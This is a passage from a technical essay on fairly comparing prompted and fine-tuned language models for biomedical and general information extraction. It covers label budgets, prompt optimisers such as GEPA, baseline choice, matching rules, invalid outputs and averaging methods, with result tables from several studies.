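4. If the revision scores better on the batch, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and keeps it as a candidate.
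5. When the allowance of runs is used up, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

GEPA raised the average score of the open model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9 on six tasks, none of them extraction. Its developers stress its efficiency because it needed 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task, while the reinforcement learning method they compared it with used 24,000. But GEPA uses most of its runs to score new candidates against the same validation examples, so a low number of runs shows little about how many labelled examples it needed.

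*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) applied GEPA to a clinical task and withheld the validation inputs and answers from the model that rewrites the prompts. This limits overfitting, but the validation labels still count towards the labelled examples used, because they determine which prompts are kept.

Optimised prompts do better on extraction as well. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) compared three optimisers on extracting entities and the relations between them. All three beat the baseline prompts, and the benefit grew with more relation types in the schema and longer texts. Optimised prompts may still not beat fine-tuning, though. For an Arabic relation extraction competition, Abbas, Mazeh and colleagues (2026) also tried GEPA but submitted their fine-tuned systems (*U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026*).

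In *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) raised Qwen3-4B's F1 on few-shot TACRED from 24.0 to 29.0, still with one labelled sentence per relation in the prompt. One stage of their optimiser sampled 20,000 labelled training pairs, each made of a relation's example sentence and a query sentence. The software then scored the resulting prompts on three validation sets of 3,000 episodes, or small test problems. Since one sentence can appear in many pairs and episodes, the number of distinct labels is smaller than these totals, but it is still far more than one per relation.

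Their work belongs in the multi-distribution setting. FewRel, the second dataset they used, has different relations in its training, validation and test sets. A team that needs a new relation could therefore reuse the optimised prompt with one labelled example of that relation, if someone had already labelled a large set of other relations. "One-shot" describes only the labels per new relation and leaves out that larger set.

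The improvement on TACRED came from precision, which rose from 17.6 to 29.5, while recall fell from 38.2 to 28.5. Since the correct answer in 97% of the episodes is "no relation", the optimiser probably made the model more reluctant to answer yes. When the researchers moved a refined prompt to a different model, it improved the score in only three of eight cases, so anyone who changes the model may need the labelled data again.

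Having a model write the validation examples could save a developer the cost of labelling, but *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) warns that an optimiser that scores prompts on model-generated examples can raise its score without improving extraction. Human labels guard against this, so they have to be included when counting the labelled examples behind a few-shot result.

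### Annotation guidelines

Annotation guidelines add human knowledge of the task to a prompt without any labelled examples. They specify, for instance, whether "5 mg" is a strength or a dosage. A general language model can follow such rules directly, but an encoder can learn them only from labels. This is an advantage of prompting, so a fair comparison should allow guidelines in the prompt.

People usually write guidelines while annotating, though, as Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators did, so guidelines seldom come without labelled examples. A team with a new task has to do the same work, and the comparison should list that work separately because a count of labels would not include it.

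*A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes an earlier clinical prompt that combined annotation guidelines, instructions based on error analysis and few-shot examples. The labelled examples used for error analysis should be counted too, because finding the errors requires comparing the model's output with an answer key. Error analysis can also improve results more than demonstrations do. When Ge and colleagues added a general description of GPT-4's mistakes to a basic prompt for chemicals and diseases, F1 rose from 69.4 to 74.6, while five demonstrations written as whole sentences raised it only to 73.0. They argue that a few training examples are enough to spot the common errors. If so, error analysis adds few labels, but the developer should still report them.

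### When the developer does have validation data

Practitioners can object that the true few-shot setting rarely occurs in practice. A hospital should check an extraction system on labelled notes before using it, and once it has 200 of them, it would be unreasonable not to use them to improve the prompt. On this view, tuned few-shot results describe the performance users will get, and the strict protocol makes prompting look worse than it is.

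The objection is right about practice, but if the labels exist, the fine-tuned model must have them too. Perez and colleagues recommend comparing a tuned few-shot system with a supervised one that uses the same total number of labels, $|D_{\text{train}}| + |D_{\text{val}}|$. In the invented example, the ten-example prompt that won on the development set should therefore be compared with an encoder that has 410 labels. The encoder's developer could train on 330 and use 80 to decide when to stop, or choose the stopping point by cross-validation and then train on all 410.

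This comparison can favour the encoder, because tuning a prompt makes poor use of labels. Picking one prompt out of 12 extracts at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of information from the 400 development abstracts, while fine-tuning can learn from every tag. An optimiser that rewrites the prompt can extract more. If the prompted model still wins when both models get 410 labelled abstracts, that is strong evidence for the equal-labels claim at that number of labels.

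Using labels to check a system also differs from using them to choose one. A hospital that scores a single finished prompt on its 200 notes, to see whether it meets the threshold $\tau$, has used no labels to build the system. If it scores ten prompts and keeps the best, the notes have become selection data, and the best prompt's score tends to overstate its accuracy. With ten prompts that each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best score on 200 notes would be about 84% on average. Prompts that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but the hospital still needs fresh labelled notes to measure the chosen prompt's accuracy.

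Labelled examples should be counted the same way for fine-tuned systems. Abbas and colleagues trained on 15,686 relation instances and used 1,687 more to choose among versions of their models, for a total of 17,373. They also made 22 of the 30 submissions to the blind test that the organisers allowed each team, whereas Perez and colleagues recommend evaluating on the test set only once if possible. The best encoder scored 92.69 and the best single fine-tuned language model 92.98, a gap that could easily come from picking the highest of several submissions for each.

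## Choosing the fine-tuned model to compare against

A fair comparison depends on which model is fine-tuned, as well as on giving both sides the same labels. Researchers seldom fine-tune the model they prompt. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3 and PubMedBERT the same 100 labelled examples, but GPT-3 has 1,750 times as many weights and was pretrained mostly on web text, while PubMedBERT was pretrained on biomedical articles. If one scores higher, the reason could be the method, the size or the pretraining text.

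### What each comparison isolates

Researchers who compare prompting with fine-tuning usually change four other things at the same time: the model, its size, the domain of its pretraining text and the number of labels. Call the prompted model $A$ and the fine-tuned model $B$. With $P$ and $F$ as before, and a subscript for the model, the gap that most studies report splits into three parts:

$$P_A(n) - F_B(N) = \underbrace{P_A(n) - F_A(n)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{F_A(n) - F_A(N)}_{\text{labels}} + \underbrace{F_A(N) - F_B(N)}_{\text{model}}$$

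The intermediate scores cancel, so the equation always holds. A researcher who measures only $P_A(n)$ and $F_B(N)$ can calculate only the sum, not its parts. Finding the parts requires fine-tuning $A$ as well, once on $n$ labels and once on all $N$. The model part still combines the effects of architecture, size and pretraining domain, and separating those requires comparing more pairs of models.

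| Held the same | Changed | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, labels | Method | Whether updating the weights beats prompting |
| Model, method | Labels | The value of more annotation |
| Model family, method, labels | Size | The value of more weights |
| Model, size, method, labels | Extra pretraining on text from the domain | The value of domain pretraining |
| Nothing | Everything | Which of two finished systems scores higher |

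A comparison that varies everything at once is still useful. A hospital choosing between an encoder it can train and a commercial model it can only prompt needs to know which scores higher, whatever the cause. But the result holds only for those two systems, and a better encoder or a newer commercial model could reverse it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

It is hard to use the same model for both prompting and fine-tuning in a comparison. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) proposed T-Few, a recipe for fine-tuning on 20 to 70 examples with the same settings for every task. It trains for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step, adjusting only a few vectors that rescale the model's internal activations. T-Few beat in-context learning even when the prompted model was 16 times larger.

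That result seems to favour fine-tuning strongly, since the fine-tuned model was smaller. However, Liu and colleagues started from T0, an 11-billion-weight model already trained on many labelled datasets rewritten as prompts, and some of T-Few's advantage may come from those earlier labels. Perez and colleagues call this setting multi-distribution few-shot learning. Liu and colleagues also used nine public datasets to design T-Few. RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks with no validation set, was a cleaner test, and T-Few beat the previous best result on it by six points.

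Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model. They objected that earlier researchers had mostly compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder 500 times smaller. They used seven sizes of the open model OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. At each size, they gave both methods the same 16 examples, and they repeated the experiment with ten different sets of examples. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing.

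On test data like the training data, the two methods scored about the same. Mosbach and colleagues then used test sets designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. On these, models fine-tuned for the sentence-inference task RTE beat prompted models of the same size by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and by 11 at 13 billion. At 30 billion, prompting was 2 points ahead. If they had compared the prompted 30-billion-weight model with a fine-tuned model of 125 million weights, as earlier studies in effect did, prompting would have won by 11 points, almost entirely because of the difference in size.

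Mosbach and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models an advantage by using scores on the whole evaluation set, which has far more than 16 labels, to choose when to stop training. They called this unrealistic and found that 50 examples were enough to tell good stopping points from bad ones. Counting those 50, the fine-tuned models needed at least 66 labels, compared with 16 for the prompted models. The tasks also have only two possible answers, so the results don't show how well either method would work with a schema of dozens of types.

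The evidence from extraction is more lopsided. In *PVminerLLM*, researchers prompted four open models and then fine-tuned the same four. The texts are 1,137 messages and survey answers, mostly from patients. For each one, the model has to assign labels from 8 broad codes and 26 finer sub-codes, such as economic stability, and copy out the words that justify each label. The F1 scores for sub-codes were:

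| Model | No demonstrations | One | Two | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 43.7 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.8 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.2 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 72.0 |

Every model gained at least 29 points from fine-tuning. The table also shows why size and method are hard to separate. The prompted 70-billion model scores 20.8 points below the fine-tuned 1.5-billion model. One way to split that gap is to go through the fine-tuned 70-billion model. On that route, the larger model is worth 8.8 points and staying with a prompt costs 29.6. Going through the prompted 1.5-billion model instead, the larger model is worth 33.9 points and the prompt costs 54.7. Both calculations are correct. Size matters almost four times as much when these models are prompted as when they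 are fine-tuned, so no single number describes its effect. (Part of the difference may also come from Qwen and Llama being different model families.)

The fine-tuned and prompted models in this table differ in both method and number of labels. The fine-tuned models made ten passes over the training messages, while the prompts contained at most two labelled messages. The whole collection has only about 46,000 words, so a prompt could have held hundreds of messages, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 500 demonstrations. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 29-point gap came from updating the weights and how much from the extra labels.

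Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, came closer to giving prompting and fine-tuning the same labeled data. Their corpus has 1,041 reference articles on rare diseases, 729 of them for training. They fine-tuned on those 729 and also used them as the pool from which software selected up to 16 demonstrations for each test article. They used the 104 validation articles both to find errors to warn the model about in the prompts and to decide when to stop fine-tuning. However, they prompted GPT-4o and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

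| Entity type | GPT-4o, no demonstrations | GPT-4o, best few-shot | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | BioClinicalBERT, copied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| Other disease | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.478 | 0.541 | 0.538 |
| Symptom | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.614 | 0.648 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting on all four types, even though the design favoured prompting in two ways. The prompted model was larger, and the few-shot column reports the best of up to 36 combinations of demonstration count and selection method, chosen by test score. Comparing prompted GPT-4o with fine-tuned GPT-4o would probably show a wider gap. The symptom row is the least certain because the test articles mention only 53 symptoms.

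The last column comes from an earlier study, in which Shyr and colleagues fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical text, on the same corpus. Xi and colleagues emphasise that few-shot prompting beats this encoder on rare diseases, by 0.776 to 0.704, but the encoder scores about ten points higher on the average of all four entity types.

### A half-billion-weight model against GPT-5.4

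Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, reversed the usual mismatch in size. They fine-tuned five open models, with 360 million to 3 billion weights, on relation extraction. Given a sentence with two entities already identified, the model writes the name of the relation between them. The best model under a billion weights was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained on up to 200,000 examples from seven general datasets of news, Wikipedia and web text.

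They then ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same test sentences. The prompt contained an instruction, the names of the allowed relations, the sentence and its two entities, but no definitions or demonstrations. The fine-tuned Qwen model received the same information plus two demonstrations, and its training inputs had also contained two demonstrations. The table also includes a version of the Qwen model that they trained and tested without demonstrations, and RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight encoder that they fine-tuned separately on each dataset. The scores are micro-F1, excluding the null class.

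| Dataset | Qwen 0.5B, two demonstrations | Qwen 0.5B, none | RoBERTa-base | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 0.647 | 0.496 | 0.645 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| SemEval | 0.856 | 0.646 | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| CoNLL04 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| NYT11 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.817 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| GIDS | 0.883 | 0.502 | 0.850 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| Re-DocRED | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
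| REBEL | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

The Qwen model with two demonstrations beat both commercial models on every dataset, averaging 0.83 against 0.69 and 0.66. Without the demonstrations, its average is only 0.02 above GPT-5.4's, and it loses to GPT-5.4 on TACRED, SemEval and GIDS. For a matched comparison, Christou and Tsoumakas point to the larger 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, which they also trained and tested without demonstrations. It averaged 0.821 and beat both commercial models on all seven datasets. Fine-tuned small models therefore win under this protocol, but the half-billion-weight Qwen's 0.83 overstates its lead over a system with the same prompt.

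In the notation of the four claims, this experiment compares $P(0)$ with $F(N)$, where $N$ runs to tens of thousands of examples for some datasets. It shows that a developer who already has a labelled corpus of that size should train on it rather than rely on a minimal prompt. It doesn't test GPT-5.4 with guidelines and a hundred labels, or Qwen with only a hundred labels. Christou and Tsoumakas write that their comparison "does not imply that SLMs [small language models] are intrinsically stronger", and they attribute the gap to adaptation to the task. The RoBERTa results support this explanation, since RoBERTa, an encoder design from 2019, matched the Qwen model on average and beat both commercial models on every dataset.

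Adapting to a dataset can consist of learning a simple rule, as CoNLL04 shows. Its schema has five relations, and each one always links the same ordered pair of entity types. Christou and Tsoumakas found that a lookup table from type pairs to relations scores 1.000 without any model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.926 when given the entity types but not the rule, which the fine-tuned models could learn from the training examples. Stating the rule in five more lines of the prompt might have closed most of the gap on this dataset.

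The same problem probably affects schemas with many relations, where a bare list of names explains little. On REBEL's test set, which has 268 relations, GPT-5.4 trails the Qwen model by 22 points. Answers were scored by exact match, so a sensible synonym for a relation's name counts as an error.

On two literary datasets, the fine-tuned models had a larger lead, but the reason is less clear. The best 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.833, compared with 0.578 for GPT-5.4 and 0.530 for Claude. Most of that lead comes from PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels labelled by GPT-4o. The instructions listed 48 relations, but GPT-4o's labels include 137. A small model trained on about 48,000 of these examples can learn GPT-4o's labelling patterns, while a model with only a prompt has no way to learn them. On the other dataset, Biographical, which has human labels, the lead was smaller (0.917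 to 0.832). About 23% of the Biographical test examples also appear word for word in the training set. When Christou and Tsoumakas removed them, the scores fell to 0.903 and 0.820, so the repeats do not explain the lead.

Some of their other experiments change one thing at a time. To measure the effect of size, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights under the same training. The larger model was 3.7 points better on average across all datasets and training mixes, but no better when both models were trained and tested on general text. To measure the effect of pretraining domain, they pretrained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on about 80 million extra tokens of fiction before fine-tuning it on the literary datasets. Its average score rose by 0.001. They suspect that the model had already seen many of these novels in its original pretraining, so the result may not hold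 for medicine or law, whose vocabulary is further from ordinary text.

### Weak baselines

Prompting can beat a badly chosen or badly trained fine-tuned model without performing well itself. One risk is choosing an encoder from the wrong domain, such as one pretrained only on news and web pages for a task on clinical notes, whose shorthand it has rarely encountered. Domain pretraining gave no benefit in the fiction experiment, but that is a single case, and the novels were probably in the base model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning one general and one specialised encoder, then choosing between them on validation data, reduces this risk with little extra work.

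Another risk is training the model with too few weight updates, which can be easy to miss when training is measured in epochs (passes through the data). Christou and Tsoumakas trained for two epochs on 200,000 examples in batches of eight, which comes to 50,000 updates. Two epochs on 16 examples at the same batch size would give four updates, too few to teach a model much. For this reason, Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 epochs on their small sets, and Liu and colleagues fixed the number of updates instead.

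The type of output layer also matters when labels are scarce. Mosbach and colleagues got better results with 16 examples by phrasing the task as a question for the model to complete than by adding a new classification layer. Schick and Schütze had found the same with 32 examples, but the advantage disappears with many examples.

A sound fine-tuning procedure can still give a poor result on a single run. Christou and Tsoumakas also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which scored 0.699 on NYT11, compared with 0.817 for the smaller RoBERTa-base, because it confused a few closely related location relations. Claude scored 0.692 on the same data, so a researcher who had trained only RoBERTa-large, and only once, would have concluded that prompting nearly matched fine-tuning. Christou and Tsoumakas trained every model with a single seed and advise readers to treat differences of under three points as only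 suggestive.

Copying a baseline score from an earlier paper avoids training a model, but the earlier team may have used different inputs or a different scoring rule. Xi and colleagues counted an entity as correct if its text matched an entry in the answer key, wherever it stood in the article. If Shyr and colleagues scored positions instead, the two F1 scores measure different things. The copied score also has no confidence interval and no outputs to compare article by article.

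A copied score can also make the baseline look stronger than a model the researchers could have trained themselves. On TACRED, the published score for the encoder LUKE is 0.73, while the RoBERTa-base that Christou and Tsoumakas trained reached 0.645. GPT-5.4 scored 0.531, which is 20 points below LUKE and 11 below RoBERTa-base. LUKE's inputs included the types of the two entities, which Christou and Tsoumakas left out of their TACRED data. They call comparisons with published scores approximate.

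### Weak prompts

Researchers who favour fine-tuning can make the opposite mistake and compare against a poorly prompted model. In *PVminerLLM*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.0 on both codes and sub-codes when given a minimal prompt. A longer prompt that defined the labels, listed valid combinations and fixed the output format raised those scores to 47.1 and 20.8. It also raised the 70-billion model's sub-code score from 27.2 to 43.7. Even with the minimal prompt, the 8-billion model scored 50.1 for finding the relevant passages, which suggests that it understood much of the text but could not express its answers in the schema's terms. Comparing the fine-tuned 8-billion model only with the minimal prompt would have shown a gain of 78 points on sub-codes instead of 57.

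Longer instructions do not always help, so researchers have to test them. Xi and colleagues started with a basic prompt, added a definition of each entity type, and then added rules against common mistakes. For rare diseases, F1 fell from 0.614 to 0.587 with the definitions, then rose to 0.702 with the rules. For signs, which are findings that a doctor can observe, the basic prompt did best, with an F1 of 0.392, compared with 0.278 for the prompt with both definitions and rules. A study that reports only one prompt may be reporting a bad one, but comparing several requires labeled examples, which belong in the label budget.

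Leaving out demonstrations puts a prompted model at a disadvantage when labelled examples exist. In the rare-disease study, GPT-4o scored 0.314 on ordinary diseases without demonstrations. Randomly chosen examples hardly improved that score, but choosing the examples most similar to each test article raised it to 0.518. Christou and Tsoumakas could have picked demonstrations for GPT-5.4 from thousands of training sentences, as they did for their own models.

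An old or very small model can also make prompting look worse than it is. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) tested three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Prompted with five examples, the models were right 48.5% to 53.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuned versions reached 82% to 87%. These results are useful to someone who must run GPT-2, but they are weak evidence about prompting in general because GPT-2 could not learn from its prompt. Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Christou and Tsoumakas queried GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

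Finally, a commercial model's settings can lower its score. Christou and Tsoumakas left reasoning at each provider's default and capped outputs at 64 tokens, too few for a model to work through a hard sentence before answering. They left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because fewer than 11% of its outputs on the general datasets were valid relation names. The cap may be the cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers. Such failures can be misleading. One of their own models, SmolLM3-3B trained on a mixture of general and literary examples without demonstrations, scored zero because it wrote reasoning markers where the label should have been, but scored 0.18 with reasoning switched off. On the literary datasets, about 13% of GPT-5.4's outputs and 10% of Claude's were not valid labels, and Christou and Tsoumakas note that forcing the models to choose from the schema would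 remove that part of the deficit.

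## Scoring rules, disputed labels and test data seen in pretraining

Even when the prompted and fine-tuned systems are both well built and have the same labels, their ranking can depend on the scoring rule. They tend to make different mistakes, so a rule that heavily penalises one kind of mistake favours the system that makes the other. Errors in the answer key, or test data that one of the models saw during pretraining, can also change the ranking.

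### Strict and lenient matching

Suppose an answer key lists ten symptoms. A system finds all ten but returns three with one extra word, such as "severe chest pain" where the key has "chest pain". Under strict matching, the three long spans are false positives, and the three entries they should have matched are false negatives. With seven true positives, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. Lenient matching accepts any overlapping span of the right type, so all ten count and F1 is 1.0.

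Strict matching counts each boundary error twice, as a false positive and a false negative. If the system had left out the three symptoms altogether, its precision would be 1.0, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.82, which is higher than its score with them included. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit instead. Precision averages the fraction of each output's characters that overlap with the key, and recall averages the fraction of each key entry that the output covers. "Severe chest pain" has 17 characters, 10 of which match the key. If all three long spans were like this one, precision would be 0.88, recall 1.0 and F1 0.93.

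Strict matching is useful because one word can change the meaning of a term. "Hypertension" is high blood pressure, while "pulmonary hypertension" is a disease of the arteries in the lungs, and a lenient rule accepts either as an answer for the other. But many boundaries are conventions of the schema, such as whether "severe" is part of the symptom, and lenient matching avoids penalizing a model for not following them. A fine-tuned model can learn such a convention from hundreds of labelled examples, while a prompted model has only what the guidelines and demonstrations cover.

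Strict F1 measures both extraction and adherence to the annotators' conventions. A hospital that adds records to a database its annotators have built up for years needs both. A researcher counting patients who reported chest pain needs only the extraction, so strict scores will understate how useful a prompted model would be. Some users need their own scoring rule. For example, when a hospital removes patients' names from notes before sharing them, removing an extra word does no harm, but leaving in a surname does.

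The scoring rule can change the size of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models, and which one ranks higher. In *NERdME* (2026), a dataset of research artifacts mentioned in code repositories, the best prompted model's F1 on conference names fell from 77.4 under partial matching to 47.6 under exact matching. The best fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 82.3 to 58.4, so its lead grew from 5 points to 11. In Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues' test on clinical trials, GPT-3 trailed a fine-tuned encoder when scored on single tokens but led when scored on whole trial arms.

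A prompted model can score poorly even under lenient scoring. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders and language models on 433 sentences from Japanese case reports, with a schema of 113 entity types. Its relaxed rule counted an output as correct if it had the right type and its text contained, or was contained in, the reference text.

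| System | Relaxed F1 | Exact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| NICT-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| UTH-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| MedGemma-27B, no demonstrations | 0.337 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no demonstrations | 0.273 | 0.159 |

Exact matching lowered the prompted models' scores by 35% to 42% compared with relaxed matching, and the fine-tuned models' scores by only 4% to 9%. Even under relaxed matching, the best prompted model scored less than half as high as the encoders. It struggled mainly with the schema, which requires, for example, deciding whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else. The prompt listed the type names but included no demonstrations.

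Fine-tuned language models make boundary errors too. *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 65.2% of a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model's errors on a Chinese medical dataset were spans that partly overlapped the correct one. About half of the boundary errors were within two tokens of the correct position.

Annotation conventions also determine entity types. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open language models on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news stories with four entity types, and analysed the errors of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. In a story about "Permian cash prices", the model tagged "Permian" as a location. The reference label is "miscellaneous", because the guidelines put adjectives derived from names in that class. Wrong types made up 38.2%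 of Llama's errors and 29.0% of those of a fine-tuned encoder, BERT-MRC. The encoder's most common error was missing an entity (45.5% of its errors, against 13.7% of Llama's). A prompted model with five demonstrations will probably break the conventions more often than Llama, which had trained on about 14,000 sentences annotated under these guidelines.

Evaluators who match spans by position also have to decide how to get the positions. Zhan and colleagues' models had an average F1 of 61.6 on CoNLL-2003 when trained to output the character offsets of each entity, and 93.6 when trained to copy the sentence with brackets around the entities. A model that can mark a name correctly may still be unable to count characters, so software should work out the positions from the marked text.

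### Invalid outputs

A token tagger always outputs a tag from the schema, but a generative model may output broken JSON, a relation that isn't in the schema, or a list that stops halfway. Evaluators should count these as errors, because the user loses any record that the software can't read.

Suppose 100 notes each mention one drug, and a model gives readable answers for 90 of them, 81 right and 9 wrong. An evaluator who drops the ten unreadable answers would report an F1 of 0.90. Counting them as missed drugs lowers recall to 0.81 and F1 to 0.85. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), which extracts courses, grades and credits from academic records, replaces every invalid output with an empty table, so every row in the answer key counts as missed. Han and colleagues do the same but first recover any complete entities from a list that was cut short.

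Scoring invalid outputs as empty tables doesn't penalize them on texts with nothing to extract, where an empty table is the right answer. Reporting the share of invalid outputs alongside F1, as Ye and Mitchell do, counts these failures too.

Constrained decoding prevents format errors by blocking any token that would break the required format. Han and colleagues tried it on nine prompted models, and relaxed F1 changed by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of them. The other two write out their reasoning before answering, which the constraint also blocked. One of these two scored 0.150 without the constraint, zero with it, and 0.172 when it applied only to the final answer. Format errors therefore explain very little of the prompted models' deficit on this dataset.

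Truncating the output affected the scores far more. With a limit of 900 output tokens, the eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion weights had relaxed F1 scores of 0.817 to 0.830, below both encoders. When Han and colleagues raised the limit to 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same models scored 0.882 to 0.914, above both encoders. The outputs for about a fifth of the test sentences had reached the lower limit, but those sentences contained about half of the entities. The lower scores are the right ones to report if the deployed system will have a 900-token limit, but they are weak evidence of the models' ability if the evaluator chose the limit for convenience.

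### Micro-F1, macro-F1 and a vague label

The method of averaging scores over types can also reverse a ranking. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) tested four open models from the Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 families, with 26 to 35 billion weights each, on BioREDirect, a set of hand-annotated research abstracts. The test set has 400 abstracts and 6,036 relations between genes, diseases, chemicals and genetic variants.

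Mraz and colleagues gave the models the correct entities and asked them to find the related pairs and name each relation. Each prompt contained descriptions of the relation types, taken from the annotation guidelines, and a few training examples that covered all the types. Mraz and colleagues compared pairwise extraction, which takes one call per pair of entities (ten calls for an abstract with five entities), with joint extraction, which takes one call per abstract.

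The F1 scores for finding the pair and naming its relation, with the models' reasoning switched on, were:

| Model | Pairwise, micro | Pairwise, macro | Joint, micro | Joint, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, 31 billion weights | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4, 26 billion | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-3.5, 27 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-3.5, 35 billion | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

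The supervised baseline, a PubMedBERT encoder trained on the full training set, has a micro-F1 of 0.56, which is 0.12 higher than the best prompted model's, and a macro-F1 of 0.38, which is 0.07 lower. An earlier few-shot test of the language model DeepSeek-V3, with prompts that did not describe the relation types, reached a micro-F1 of only 0.34.

The scores for each relation show where the two averages come from. The prompted column is for the largest Gemma model, using joint extraction.

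| Relation | Test instances | Prompted | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 2,759 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Positive correlation | 1,751 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Negative correlation | 1,192 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cotreatment | 172 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Bind | 136 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Comparison | 13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Conversion | 13 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Annotators used "Association" as the fallback label when a text linked two entities but they could not confidently pick a more specific relation. It makes up 46% of the test instances, and the prompted model trails the encoder most on this label. If each type's F1 is weighted by its number of instances, which only approximates micro-F1, Association accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between these two systems.

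The prompted models often chose a more specific relation where the answer key lists Association. Sometimes the text didn't support the more specific relation, but in other cases the key is debatable. For example, one abstract states that the RNA molecule SNHG15 "was found to bind to miR-18a", a smaller RNA molecule, but the key lists that pair as an Association. A model that answers "Bind" gets a false positive for Bind and a false negative for Association.

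An encoder trained on the annotated corpus can learn when these annotators fell back on the vague label Association. A one-line description can't convey that habit, and the instruction to extract only explicitly stated relations may have made the prompted models less likely to use the label. The encoder is therefore the better choice for extending BioREDirect with more abstracts, but there is less reason to use it to find which molecules bind to each other, since the prompted model scores higher on that relation.

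The prompted model's lead in macro-F1 is fragile because it depends on Conversion, where the encoder scored zero and the test set has only 13 examples. The reported macro-F1 scores for Gemma match an average over eight types, with a zero for a drug interaction type that never occurs in the test set. With eight types, the 0.69 difference on Conversion adds about 0.09 to the prompted model's lead, which is only 0.07 in total. Over the six other types in the table, the encoder averages 0.54 and the prompted model 0.49.

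Mraz and colleagues warn that scores on such small types vary a lot. Bind has 136 instances, so the advantage there is better evidence that a clear definition can make up for scarce labels.

Pairwise and joint extraction differed more in their errors than in their F1 scores. Pairwise extraction had higher recall but more false positives. If an abstract described A acting on B and B acting on C, the models often reported a direct relation between A and C. Joint extraction was more precise but missed relations in crowded abstracts, and it cost up to 25 times less. A middle setting with five entities per call recovered some of the lost recall.

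Mraz and colleagues discarded outputs that broke the schema, such as a relation that the schema does not allow between two entity types. Those outputs counted as missing answers instead of false positives, which slightly inflated the models' precision. They did not score the direction of a relation or whether it was a new finding, although the dataset has labels for both.

### Disputed answer keys

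The binding example suggests that some of a model's "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. *GenRES* (2024) gives a clear case from another relation dataset, where no competent system should reproduce the key's entry that Barrick Gold, a mining company, lived in Toronto.

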